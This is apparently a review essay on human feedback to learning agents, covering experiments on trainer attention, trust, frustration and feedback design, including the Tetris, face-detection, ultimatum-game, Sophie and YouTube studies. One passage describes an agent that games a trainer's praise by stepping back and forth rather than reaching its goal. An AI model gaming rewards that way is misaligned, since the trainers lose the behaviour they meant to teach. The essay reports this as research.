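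Nineteen people trained the ordinary agent, and 30 trained the one that reacted to them. Another 30 trained an agent that misbehaved just as much, but at times set by someone else's feedback. This third group helped separate the effect of bad play in general from that of bad play that followed the trainer's own silence.

Across all trainers in the main analysis, the researchers found no significant difference in how often people gave feedback. The ordinary agents learned to play significantly better than those in either misbehaving group (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024).

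Knox and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only those trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines. They reasoned that trainers wouldn't notice misbehavior in an agent that played badly anyway. In this group, trainers whose agents reacted to them gave more feedback than trainers with ordinary agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

The selection makes even this result doubtful. It kept 16 people with the ordinary agent but ten in each of the other groups, partly because removing one trainer also removed the person matched with them. Anyone who trained a good agent despite its misbehaviour was probably unusually attentive to begin with. The paper still concludes that misbehaviour can increase a teacher's attention, and Li and colleagues repeat the claim in later papers without mentioning that the full sample showed no such effect.

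Bad placements may have lowered the scores by giving the agent practice at telling mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell good moves from the best. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback. Knox and colleagues suggest testing this by replacing everyone's feedback with scores from one fixed rule and training the agents again. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the cause would be the placements rather than the trainers' feedback.

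Another experiment in the same paper tested whether people need to believe that their feedback has an effect. Twenty-seven people knew they were training an agent, while 30 believed they were only commenting on a recording, though the agent was learning from them too. The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over the alternatives by more than four to one on both measures.

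This seems to conflict with the experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool, in which people changed their answers when they thought they were training an AI. The tasks may explain the difference, since a Tetris placement that leaves a hole is bad whether or not the feedback trains an AI, whereas people judging by their own norms may want to set a good example. The Tetris sessions were also short, and the instructions asked people to respond to good and bad moves, so they had little reason to stop giving feedback even if they thought it had no effect.

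### More useful things to show a trainer

Studies suggest that people can teach a robot better when they are shown what it has learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes an experiment in which people taught a robot more accurately when a display showed what it had learned and what it was uncertain about than when they had to work this out from its movements. In *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021), people guiding a robot arm could see or feel its uncertainty as it moved, which helped them look for the part of the movement it hadn't yet learned.

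These teachers physically guided the robot or showed it what to do. A teacher who learns that the robot is uncertain about one part of a movement can demonstrate that part again. But a Tetris trainer who sees a tall bar can only reward or punish the placement, and may have no opinion about whether it was good. Li and colleagues warn that more feedback helps only if people don't feel forced to judge things they feel neutral about. A third button for "no opinion" might have let people respond to the bar without adding noise to the training data.

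A display can also show the agent's intended action. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a robot look towards what it predicted was the right next step. This can improve people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot can do. Unlike the uncertainty graph, it also lets the teacher see when the robot is confident but wrong.

Showing an agent's uncertainty may be most useful for helping trainers decide when to stop. In *AI2T* (2024), people taught a computer tutor to solve problems step by step, and those who noticed its certainty scores used them to judge when it had learned enough. Li and colleagues wanted their graph to keep people training, but a cue to stop would have suited their Tetris agents, which stopped improving long before many people stopped training them.

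A more basic limitation of the performance graph is that it requires a score, which developers who rely on human feedback usually don't have. They could instead plot the approval the agent expects from its trainer, but a trainer could raise that line by rewarding everything the agent does.

It would be safer to keep some of the trainer's responses out of training and show how often the agent predicts them correctly. Random presses would lower this figure because they are unpredictable, so the trainer would have a reason to give careful feedback as well as frequent feedback.

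## Correcting a system that may not improve

The Tetris trainers could see whether their agent was improving, but people who correct ordinary software often can't. Someone who fixes a wrong label in a photo app, for example, may never learn whether the app used the correction. Two studies from 2020 tested how making corrections affects people's opinion of a system. One found that correcting the system lowered trust, while the other found that it could raise trust and reduce frustration.

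### Ignored input in human teams

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) based their predictions in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* on research about groups of people. They cite a 1995 study in which members of decision-making teams trusted their leader more, and were more confident that the team had decided correctly, when the leader considered their input. In a 1996 study, people thought a decision procedure was fairer and more trustworthy when they had a say in it. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, both studies also found that giving input lowered trust if the decision-makers then ignored it.

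If people treat software like a team leader, asking them for corrections should raise their trust in a system that improves and lower their trust in one that doesn't.

### A face detector that never learned

To test this, Honeycutt and colleagues had 153 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk review 90 photos in three rounds of 30. A computer system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face, but the researchers had drawn the boxes and planned all the mistakes. About half the mistakes were boxes around things that weren't faces, and the rest were faces without a box.

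Every participant said whether the boxes on each photo were correct. One group also had to fix the errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections before the next round, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other group couldn't change the boxes and thought their answers would just go to the researchers at the end. The degrees of freedom in the paper's statistics imply that the first group had 78 people and the second had 75.

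The system's accuracy followed one of three fixed schedules, whatever people did:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 70% | 80% | 90% | 18 |
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 80% | 18 |
| Worsening | 90% | 80% | 70% | 18 |

Because the total number of errors was always 18, people in all three versions had the same amount to correct.

### Effects on perceived accuracy and trust

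After each round, people estimated how accurate the system had been. Those who made corrections gave lower estimates than those who only marked the results right or wrong (p < 0.01). At the end, everyone rated three statements, such as "The system performs reliably", from 1 to 7, and the average was used to measure trust. These ratings were also lower among the people who made corrections (p < 0.01).

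Both differences were a little under half a standard deviation. For trust, this means that if one person from each group were picked at random, the one who had made corrections would report less trust about 63% of the time.

People noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, but this had no detectable effect on their trust. Making corrections was associated with lower trust, and there was no sign that improvement prevented this, even though the improving system appeared to make fewer mistakes in response to the corrections.

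The evidence that improvement made no difference is weaker than the evidence for the overall drop in trust. Each combination of task and version had only about 25 people. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the improving and worsening versions only if the effect of correcting differed between them by more than twice its average size. Improvement may therefore have reduced the effect without the researchers detecting it.

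Among people who made corrections, those who saw the system improve agreed more with the statement "The system correctly uses the information I enter" than those who saw constant accuracy, by about 0.7 standard deviations (p < 0.05). Those who saw improvement therefore gave the system some credit for learning, although it had not learned anything.

People who saw the system get worse did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these people remembered giving a lot of feedback, because they had nine errors to fix in the last round, while people who saw the system improve had three. With about 26 people in each group, the result could also be due to chance.

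The constant version only weakly simulated being ignored. Nobody told participants that the system had discarded their corrections, and someone who saw six errors in every round could have assumed that the later photos were harder. A team member who watches a leader dismiss a suggestion has much clearer evidence of being ignored.

The study also measured trust, not frustration, so it can't show that people become frustrated when their feedback seems to change nothing.

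*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports three experiments covering both objective and subjective feedback. It again concludes that giving feedback lowers trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improves, but only for tasks with an objectively correct answer, such as deciding whether a photo contains a face. There is often no correct choice between two friendly chatbot replies, so the finding may not apply to raters who compare them.

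### Why correcting might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues think correcting errors makes them easier to remember. Accepting a correct result was quick, while fixing a wrong one meant finding the problem and editing the boxes. People may therefore have remembered the 18 errors better than the 72 correct results, and judged the system accordingly.

This is plausible, and it would explain why both perceived accuracy and trust fell. But the researchers didn't test anyone's memory. They could have shown people some of the photos again at the end and asked which ones the system had got wrong. If the people who had made corrections remembered more errors but no more correct results, the explanation would be much stronger.

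The group that made corrections also had more work to do, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have found it inconvenient. Someone who resents having to draw a missing box may give the system lower marks for everything. Beck and colleagues varied this kind of extra work on its own among people checking a model's suggested answers, but they were studying how well people caught errors, not how much they trusted the model.

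Only the people who made corrections had to sit through two 45-second waits. These are a noticeable interruption in a study that took about 14 minutes, and people may think a system is worse because it is slow.

The groups also heard different things about how their answers would be used. Someone who believes a system is learning may hold it to a higher standard and be less forgiving when it misses another face, while someone whose answers are only going to researchers has no reason to feel let down.

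If waiting or disappointment were the main cause, the gap between the groups' estimates should have been smallest after the first round, before people had seen the system supposedly learn. The researchers found no significant change in the gap from round to round. This makes those two explanations somewhat less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish between memory and extra work as causes, since both would have affected people from the start.

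A clearer experiment would make everyone wait and vary the other two differences separately. Some people would fix errors and others would only mark them, and half of each group would believe that the system was learning. If fixing errors lowered trust even among people who expected no learning, the promise of learning could not fully explain the loss of trust.

Participants also had no choice about giving feedback. In most products, people correct an error only when they want to, and Honeycutt and colleagues point out that voluntary corrections might affect trust differently.

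### An experiment that measured frustration

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked participants about frustration. Participants imagined that they had to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball messages and were deciding whether to use a model to help. They reviewed the model's labels for 20 emails.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 180 new people each time. The weaker model was trained on 16 emails, was right about 76% of the time, and got five of the 20 emails wrong. The stronger model was trained on 200, was right about 94% of the time, and got two wrong.

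Half the participants saw an explanation for each answer, which listed the three words that had most influenced the model. Participants were also split into three feedback groups. One could give no feedback, one corrected or confirmed the model's label, and one suggested three words that the model should use. Each of the six combinations of explanation and feedback had about 30 people.

The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would learn from it after all 20 emails. Nobody ever saw an updated model. At the end, people rated their agreement with several statements, including "I would feel frustrated if I were to use this model". The paper's charts show the following shares who agreed at least slightly:

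| Feedback allowed | Weaker model, no explanation | Weaker model, explanation | Stronger model, no explanation | Stronger model, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 7% | 23% |
| Correct or confirm labels | 27% | 62% | 20% | 27% |
| Suggest words | 23% | 48% | 20% | 10% |

With the weaker model, explanations increased frustration and both kinds of feedback reduced it. With the stronger model, neither made a significant difference. The apparent differences in the last two columns come from very few people, since 7% is two of 30 people and 23% is seven.

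Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to be especially frustrating when people could see what was wrong but couldn't fix it. People who saw explanations of the weaker model and couldn't give feedback were indeed the most frustrated. But explanations raised frustration by at least as much when people could give feedback, so this looks like two separate effects added together. The statistical test found no sign of anything more. (The paper gives its p-value as 0.094, but the accompanying figures imply about 0.94.)

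*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of research on correcting language models, cites this study as showing that explanations without feedback are the most frustrating condition "in general situations". This overstates the result, because the experiment found no clear effect on frustration when the model was good.

People's comments suggest that they were frustrated mainly because the weaker model was bad and the explanations made this obvious. The three highlighted words were often poor clues, and 77% of the words people suggested themselves were not ones the model had relied on. The researchers report that 81% of people who saw explanations thought the model was "not good enough", compared with 26% of those who didn't. These figures are inconsistent with the 40% reported for everyone combined, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

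The frustration question was about using the model in future, not about whether giving feedback was annoying or how people felt when the same mistake came back. The experiment shows that people expected to be less frustrated with a bad model if they had been able to correct it, but it can't show what would have happened if they had then watched it repeat its mistakes.

### Why one study found more trust and the other less

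With the weaker email model, people who gave feedback trusted the model more than those who gave none. Honeycutt and colleagues found the opposite, although their face detector was about as accurate. With the stronger email model, feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. However, people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanations (p < 0.05).

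The amount of extra work may explain part of the contrast. In the email study, everyone also told the researchers what each email was about, so people who corrected the model only had to repeat much the same answer. In the face study, fixing an error took much more effort than marking it. But suggesting three words for every email is also hard work, and people who did this still trusted the weaker model more than people who gave no feedback did.

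The timing of the trust questions may matter more. Before anyone could check whether the model had learned, Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people whether they would trust it. Honeycutt and colleagues asked after two supposed updates. A promise that a system will learn may raise trust until people can see the results. But the people who corrected the face detector seem to have trusted it less when the results were good, so disappointment can't easily explain everything.

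The studies agree more on perceived accuracy. People who suggested words to the weaker email model rated it less accurate than people who gave no feedback did (p < 0.05), even though they trusted it more. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that thinking about how to fix mistakes may make them more noticeable. But people may still trust a flawed system if they think it is about to improve.

### Expecting a system to learn by itself

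Many people in the email study expected the model to improve even when they couldn't give it feedback. With the weaker model, 47% of this group thought it would do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who corrected labels and 76% of those who suggested words.

The researchers also showed people an email the model had mislabeled and asked how the model would label it now. Among people who had given no feedback, 53% thought the model would label it correctly. Only 13% of this group explained in their comments that the model had nothing to learn from. Others believed that such programs get better with use, and one participant in the second experiment wrote of a machine that "gains consciousness".

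A developer therefore can't avoid raising expectations by saying nothing about learning. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend telling people what the system will do with their feedback and how accurate it could become. This would be useful even when feedback improves the system, because the improvement may be too small for them to notice.

After the experiment, the researchers retrained the models on each person's feedback. The table shows how many errors the average updated model would make in 20 emails.

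| Model | Before feedback | After correcting labels | After suggesting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 4.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Stronger | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Someone who had corrected the weaker model might notice the change, but someone who had corrected the stronger one would have to review about 140 more emails, on average, to see one fewer error. Corrections have the least visible effect on good systems, and a person who sees no change may wrongly conclude that theirs were ignored.

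### Choosing differently when an AI will learn

Telling people that a system will learn can also change the feedback they give. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers that seem unfair.

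In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers for splitting $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair. They told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. These people rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01), but the two groups treated fair offers about the same.

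The people training the AI could have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI might offer them more money next time. A second experiment, with about 335 people, therefore added a group whose AI would only play against other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and its rejection rate was about the same as that of people training an AI for themselves. The effect was 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in the first experiment.

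Treiman and colleagues conclude that people will give up money to make an AI fair, even for strangers. But the amounts were tiny. Participants received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about half a cent on average. They might have behaved differently if the amounts had been larger.

Some people who were training the AI may also have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched. In every round, they saw a picture of a webcam and a note that the offer would train AI, while the control group saw neither. A control group that saw the same webcam with a note saying "Offer used for research" would have helped to rule this out.

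The effect can outlast the training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers reported five experiments. They invited people back to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. People who had previously trained an AI still rejected unfair offers more often, which the researchers describe as a habit.

It isn't clear why people change their choices. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and Kool said people may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future (*Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Washington University in St. Louis, 2024).

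The researchers studied this further in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025). This time, some people trained an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later. If the AI learned to accept unfair offers, the people making those offers could keep more of the money. A person trying to earn the most should therefore have accepted unfair offers during training, but people still tended to reject them. Treiman and colleagues take this as evidence of intuition rather than deliberation. The result suggests that people weren't trying to maximise their earnings, but someone who deliberated and wanted a fair AI would have made the same choices.

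### Telling raters that their feedback counts

None of these experiments shows that telling raters their answers matter makes them take more care. In the Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, people gave about as much feedback whether or not they knew they were training the agent.

The message may instead change what people choose. A rater comparing an honest but blunt comment on a poem with a flattering one might enjoy receiving the flattering comment but choose the blunt one after reading that an AI will learn from the answer. A developer who wants to know how an assistant should behave may welcome this shift, but it may mislead one who wants to predict which reply users will like.

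This example goes beyond the evidence, because many comparisons of AI answers lack a familiar rule of fairness like the one in the ultimatum game. Professional raters also usually know they are helping to build an AI system, so a developer can seldom compare informed raters with uninformed ones. In practice, the developer chooses how prominent and specific to make the message.

Two guides recommend showing people that their feedback has an effect. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) lists "always honoring feedback" among its principles, because people may stop giving feedback if a system disregards it. It also recommends telling people what their feedback changed. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to display corrected content immediately and not to make people repeat a correction. It warns that relying on corrections to make up for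 poor results may erode trust.

These are sensible rules for an app that can remember one person's correction. They are harder to follow when a developer combines thousands of raters' answers to train a shared model, since raters disagree and the model can't satisfy them all. The developer could still honestly tell raters when it will next train the model and that it will combine their answers with many others'. This promises less than the message in the face-detection study, which led people to expect a change within 45 seconds.

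Developers should also show the same wording to everyone whose answers go into one dataset, or at least record which wording each person saw. If half the raters see a reminder about training on every screen, their answers may differ from everyone else's because of the reminder. To measure its effect, a developer should compare separate groups of people. Showing the reminder to the same raters for a week and then removing it could hide the effect, because people in the ultimatum game kept up their new behaviour after the training ended.

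## Frustration among people teaching a learning agent

The people who corrected the email model said how frustrated they expected to be if they used it. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) instead asked people, right after they trained an agent, how frustrated they had been.

Researchers have compared two kinds of feedback, critique and advice. Critique is a judgement of what the agent has just done, such as "good" or "bad". Advice tells the agent what to do next, such as "move left". Either can help an agent learn the same task, but a trainer sees the effect of advice at once and may never notice the effect of a critique.

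### Critique after the act and advice before it

The task was a Minecraft-style game in which an agent had to find an injured person after a radiation leak and take him to the exit while avoiding the radiation. Trainers spoke to the agent, and software turned their speech into text.

Both agents used Bayesian Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation and how uncertain that estimate is. They differed in how they used the trainer's words.

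The critique agent used a method called Policy Shaping, which treats each "good" or "bad" as evidence about whether the last move was right for that square of the map. A "bad" makes the agent less likely to repeat the move on that square. But the agent has usually left the square by the time the feedback arrives, so the trainer has to wait for it to return to see any effect. A "bad" also counts against only one of the four directions.

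The advice agent used Newtonian Action Advice, which Krening and Feigh designed to be less frustrating. The name compares advice to a push. If the trainer says "right", the agent immediately moves right and keeps going for a set number of steps, then chooses its own moves again. It also stores "right" for the squares it crosses, and goes right again whenever it returns to one of them. New advice replaces old advice, so the trainer can correct a mistake.

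A designer sets the number of steps by multiplying the seconds an instruction should last by the agent's steps per second. At two steps per second, a three-second instruction needs six steps. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with two to eight seconds and never going below half a second, because the trainer might not notice such a short response.

In a simulation with five steps per instruction, "down" and "right" were enough to complete the task in ten moves. A critique agent that tried the four directions at random on each square, never repeating a rejected move, would make an average of 1.5 wrong moves per square before finding the correct one. A trainer would therefore have to say "bad" about 15 times to teach it the same route.

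### What the 24 trainers reported

None of the 24 trainers was an expert in machine learning. In an earlier version of the paper, Krening and Feigh (2018) mention a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Everyone trained both agents, some starting with critique and others with advice, and stopped when they were satisfied or no longer wanted to continue. After each agent, they rated their frustration and four other aspects of the experience from 0 to 10.

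Twenty-four people each rated both agents, and they found the advice agent less frustrating than the critique agent (p = 0.0046). With that many people, the p-value implies an average difference of about 0.64 standard deviations. If the differences between people's two ratings followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of them would have found the critique agent more frustrating.

Trainers also thought the advice agent was more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input, and better at the task. The evidence for a difference was strongest for speed of response (p = 0.000002) and weakest for performance (p = 0.035).

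People's comments pointed to four main influences on frustration: whether the agent made them feel powerless, whether they could understand its choices, how complicated their instructions had to be, and whether it acted on them immediately. Nobody mentioned the agent's reward or the training time. Krening and Feigh conclude that developers can't improve the trainer's experience just by improving measures like these.

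But the advice agent also earned more reward and finished in fewer steps, so some of the frustration may have come from watching the critique agent do badly. Trainers may have felt powerless because the agent kept walking into the radiation.

The language software could also have contributed to the frustration. The advice agent only had to recognise four words, while the critique agent let people speak freely and used a program trained on film reviews to classify their remarks as positive or negative. If that program classified "You're wasting time" as praise, the agent would have learned the opposite of what the trainer meant. Krening and Feigh don't report how often such errors happened.

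The paper says that the two methods took equal effort because the number of instructions didn't differ significantly (p = 0.26). That result doesn't show that the numbers were equal, and people spent longer training the critique agent. Judging whether a move was good may also take a different amount of thought from choosing the next one.

### Four ways of following the same advice

Another experiment by the same researchers avoided some of these problems by using advice throughout and varying how the agent responded. In 2021, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, extended it to mazes that the trainer could only partly see. Trainers gave advice with the arrow keys to four versions of the agent:

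| Version | What the agent does after a key press |
|---|---|
| One-step | Takes one step in that direction |
| Five-step | Takes five steps in that direction, unless the trainer interrupts |
| Delayed | Stands still for two seconds, then takes one step |
| Unreliable | Follows the advice 60% of the time |

The agent had to find a character near the end of the maze. Trainers saw the maze at an angle from above, with part of it hidden, and also from where the agent stood. In the first study, 24 people trained all four versions in a maze without hazards. In the second, 30 people did the same in a maze where stepping into water ended the attempt.

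The unreliable agent was by far the most frustrating. The gap inferred from the statistical results is about five points out of ten in the first maze and about three in the second, assuming the other versions were as frustrating as one another. An agent that follows each instruction 60% of the time has an 8% chance of following five in a row. The unreliable agent also took more steps and earned less reward than the others, so people may have disliked its poor results as well as its failure to follow instructions.

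An agent that always follows its trainer's advice can't discover when that advice is wrong. Krening and Feigh say that a designer could let the agent depart from advice occasionally to encourage exploration. They chose not to, because they had found that people became more frustrated when an agent seemed to disregard their advice.

When trainers could see everything, they rated the delayed agent worst. In the partly hidden mazes, people rated it about as well as the one-step and five-step versions, and in the maze with water it caused the least frustration. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the pause gives people time to decide on the next move, and they recommend a short delay when trainers have a limited view.

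That recommendation needs more testing. The researchers tried only one length of pause, and different people took part in each study. The delayed agent also took much longer to train in the maze with water. Trainers may welcome a pause while they are thinking but find it annoying once they have decided, so a better design might pause only when the trainer asks it to.

Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to explain in their own words how they ranked the four agents. The table shows the share who mentioned each feature as a source of frustration.

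| Feature | Maze without hazards | Maze with water |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent followed advice | 67% | 50% |
| How quickly it responded | 33% | 47% |
| Random behaviour | 33% | 27% |
| How clear its behaviour was | 33% | 23% |
| How much instruction it needed | 29% | 13% |
| Whether it improved | 0% | 7% |

Hardly any trainers mentioned improvement. The question asked them to compare the four agents, so they had no reason to bring it up if all four improved at a similar rate or none improved noticeably. The omission therefore doesn't show that trainers care about obedience and not about learning.

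### Advice that people gave for longer

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) measured how much help people gave, but not how frustrated they felt. They use "evaluative advice" to mean critique and "informative advice" to mean an instruction about the next move.

Twenty students trained a simulated car that was too weak to drive straight up a hill and had to build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley. Ten pressed a key to agree or disagree with the car's last move, and the other ten pressed a key to send it left or right. Everyone had half a second per move to respond, and the researchers had explained the best strategy beforehand.

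The students who gave instructions helped on more than twice as many moves as those who gave critique (p = 0.037). They also responded to a larger share of the moves they saw, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The clearest difference was in accuracy, which was about twice as high for instructions.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow reactions caused much of the difference in accuracy. If the car wrongly accelerates left and the student presses "disagree" slightly too late, the car may already have accelerated right, so the software penalises the correct move. An instruction to go right would probably still be correct one move later, because the best direction rarely changes.

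Students who gave instructions also scored the car higher for following their advice, but the evidence for this is weak. The p-value was 0.1146, and the researchers set their threshold for significance at exactly 0.1146, citing the small number of participants. A threshold set to match the result can't test it, and 0.1146 is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even so, the students probably did notice a difference, since the car carried out every instruction it received.

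The students who gave less critique could have stopped because they were annoyed, bored or convinced that the car had learned, so the amount of critique doesn't measure frustration either. Most people in both groups said they were happy with how much time they had spent helping.

Bignold and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people became frustrated and bored when a learning agent asked them too many questions. Some reported that they had stopped thinking about their answers.

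### How an agent can learn and still seem to ignore people

The settings in Bignold and colleagues' experiment show why critique can appear to do nothing. Each "disagree" subtracted 1 from the car's reward for that move, but because the learning rate was 0.25, the car's estimate of the move's value fell by only 0.25.

Suppose the car values going left at −3.0 and going right at −3.6, and only the trainer's feedback changes these estimates. One "disagree" lowers left to −3.25 and a second lowers it to −3.5, so the car still goes left both times. A third lowers it to −3.75, and the car goes right. Each objection lowered the estimate, but the trainer saw the car repeat the same mistake twice before its behavior changed.

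The software also divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 400 combinations and learned about each one separately. Three objections in one position therefore wouldn't directly change what the car did slightly further up the hill, even though both actions would look like the same mistake to the trainer.

Exploration adds to the confusion. Even after the car had learned what to do, it picked a random action on 5% of its moves in case it found something better.

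An agent can take even longer to apply feedback about a result to the actions that led to it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3 and discounted future rewards by 25% per step of delay.

Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 only for finishing the cake, and the robot repeats the same steps each time. The table shows the robot's estimates for the last three steps.

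| Cakes finished | Third-last step | Second-last step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

With each cake, the reward moves back one step and shrinks. The robot also chose at random between actions with nearly equal estimates, so raising an estimate by 0.02 might not change its behaviour.

Many of Sophie's trainers noticed that the agent improved in sudden jumps, usually after it had failed and started again. Once they realised that their feedback was helping, they gave more of it. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three-quarters of training, whereas feedback from the Tetris trainers declined. The increase was badly timed, because early rewards help this kind of software most.

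### Guidance that the software couldn't use

Thomaz and colleagues told people that they could reward or punish the robot Sophie but couldn't tell it what to do. People could also click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The software ignored which object they clicked, because the researchers had added this option only to see how people would use it.

Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Leaving it there didn't help bake a cake, so the rewards were probably hints about what to pick up next. Eight people gave most of their object rewards to something other than the object the robot had just used, trying to give advice through a button meant for critique.

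Many people stopped rewarding objects as training went on, and said in interviews that these rewards "did not seem to be working". They may have been frustrated, but the researchers didn't measure frustration. They may also have lost interest without becoming annoyed when they saw no effect, especially since 17 of the 18 did teach Sophie the task.

The researchers considered a similar explanation for why about 70% of all rewards were positive. People may have stopped punishing the robot because it did not seem to respond. They may also have wanted to encourage it, and several said they thought it would learn better from praise. Bignold and colleagues later found that 66% of their students' critiques were positive. Neither experiment could distinguish between these explanations.

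Thomaz and colleagues planned to have the robot undo its last action when punished, where possible, such as putting down an object it had just picked up. This would give critique some of the immediate effect that made advice less frustrating in Krening and Feigh's experiment. It would also show the trainer which action the robot had connected with the punishment.

Praise can also cause problems when people mean it as a message but the agent treats it as a reward to collect. *Can you see how I learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Ho and colleagues in which people kept using rewards to communicate even when this held back the agent's learning. For example, a trainer might praise every step towards a door and say nothing when the agent steps back. The agent could then keep collecting praise by stepping back and forth without reaching the door.

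### How feedback changes after a robot's mistakes

People seem to want to give advice most when something has gone wrong. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. In two, it added the right ingredient. In the other four, it dropped onion outside the bowl, failed to grip a cup of tomatoes, poured from an empty cup, or added dishwasher pods.

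The researchers asked everyone to help the robot do better and to mark the part of the video their feedback was about. One group of 32 people could either call the robot's behaviour good or bad or choose an instruction such as "move to left" or "close gripper". Another 30 people wrote whatever they liked.

People with fixed options mostly judged the successful videos and gave instructions for the failures. After an error, they also marked shorter parts of the video and spent more time on their feedback. People who wrote freely gave longer comments after errors and marked somewhat shorter parts (p = 0.043), but they took no longer (p = 0.67). The paper's general claim that people spend more time teaching a robot that makes errors therefore holds only for the group with fixed options.

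The error with the dishwasher pods was an exception to the preference for instructions. People rated it the worst error, but they were more likely to answer it with a simple "bad" than they were for the other mistakes. One participant explained that the problem was that the robot didn't know what belonged in a salad, not how it moved. The on-screen instructions included no way to convey which items belonged.

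A screen that offers only "good" and "bad" may therefore frustrate people when they have the most to explain. This is an inference, because Huang and colleagues didn't ask about frustration. Their participants also watched recordings, so nobody corrected a mistake and then saw the robot repeat it.

If people judge successes but give instructions after failures, a developer who trains only on the judgements will have many examples of praise and few of what went wrong. Free text doesn't fully solve this, because many people described the error without saying how to fix it.

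### What people infer from watching an agent learn

Hilpert and colleagues studied what people think an agent is learning when they watch it but can't give feedback. This restriction kept people's expectations about their own teaching from affecting what they saw. The researchers interviewed nine people and then gave a questionnaire to 34 others, who saw a cleaning robot and a robot arm at the beginning, middle and end of training.

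The 34 observers judged progress fairly well. Their average estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time and closely followed its actual improvement. Observers said the robots were not learning at all in only 12 of their nearly 200 statements about how the robots learned.

The videos condensed the learning, so this may not conflict with the idea that learning is hard to see. The cleaning robot attempted its task 10,000 times, and observers saw a selection of these attempts in 94 seconds. At five seconds per attempt, watching them all would have taken nearly 14 hours. The observers also knew what each robot was supposed to do and how it earned rewards, which a trainer may not know.

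They were less reliable about how the robots made decisions. In 90 statements, people said a robot acted on expected outcomes, and some thought it was planning or calculating a route. The cleaning robot's software looked up an estimate for each possible move, based on past attempts, and did not plan routes. Hilpert and colleagues warn that people may credit such agents with more deliberate strategy than they have. A trainer who does this might mistake a random exploratory move for a decision to ignore advice, and be more annoyed by it than someone who knew it was random.

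The condensed videos suggest a way to make slow learning visible. An interface could record the agent's behaviour periodically and show the trainer short clips from before and after the latest feedback, side by side. The trainer would see improvement that was too gradual to notice live, but not which piece of feedback had produced it. To test whether this reduces frustration, researchers would need to have people train an agent with and without the clips and ask them, as Krening and Feigh did, how frustrated they were.

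## Feedback buttons in public products

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked people for their judgements. On a public website, people press a feedback button only if they choose to, and they share the system with millions of others, so they can rarely tell what effect their feedback had.

*Does this button work?*, a 2022 study by the non-profit Mozilla, tested four feedback buttons that YouTube offers to people who don't like the videos it recommends.

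### How Mozilla tested YouTube's controls

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 volunteers who used a browser extension between December 2021 and June 2022. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on every YouTube video. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube a different message: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the fifth, the comparison group, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no button. The extension recorded every press and every video that YouTube recommended to the volunteers.

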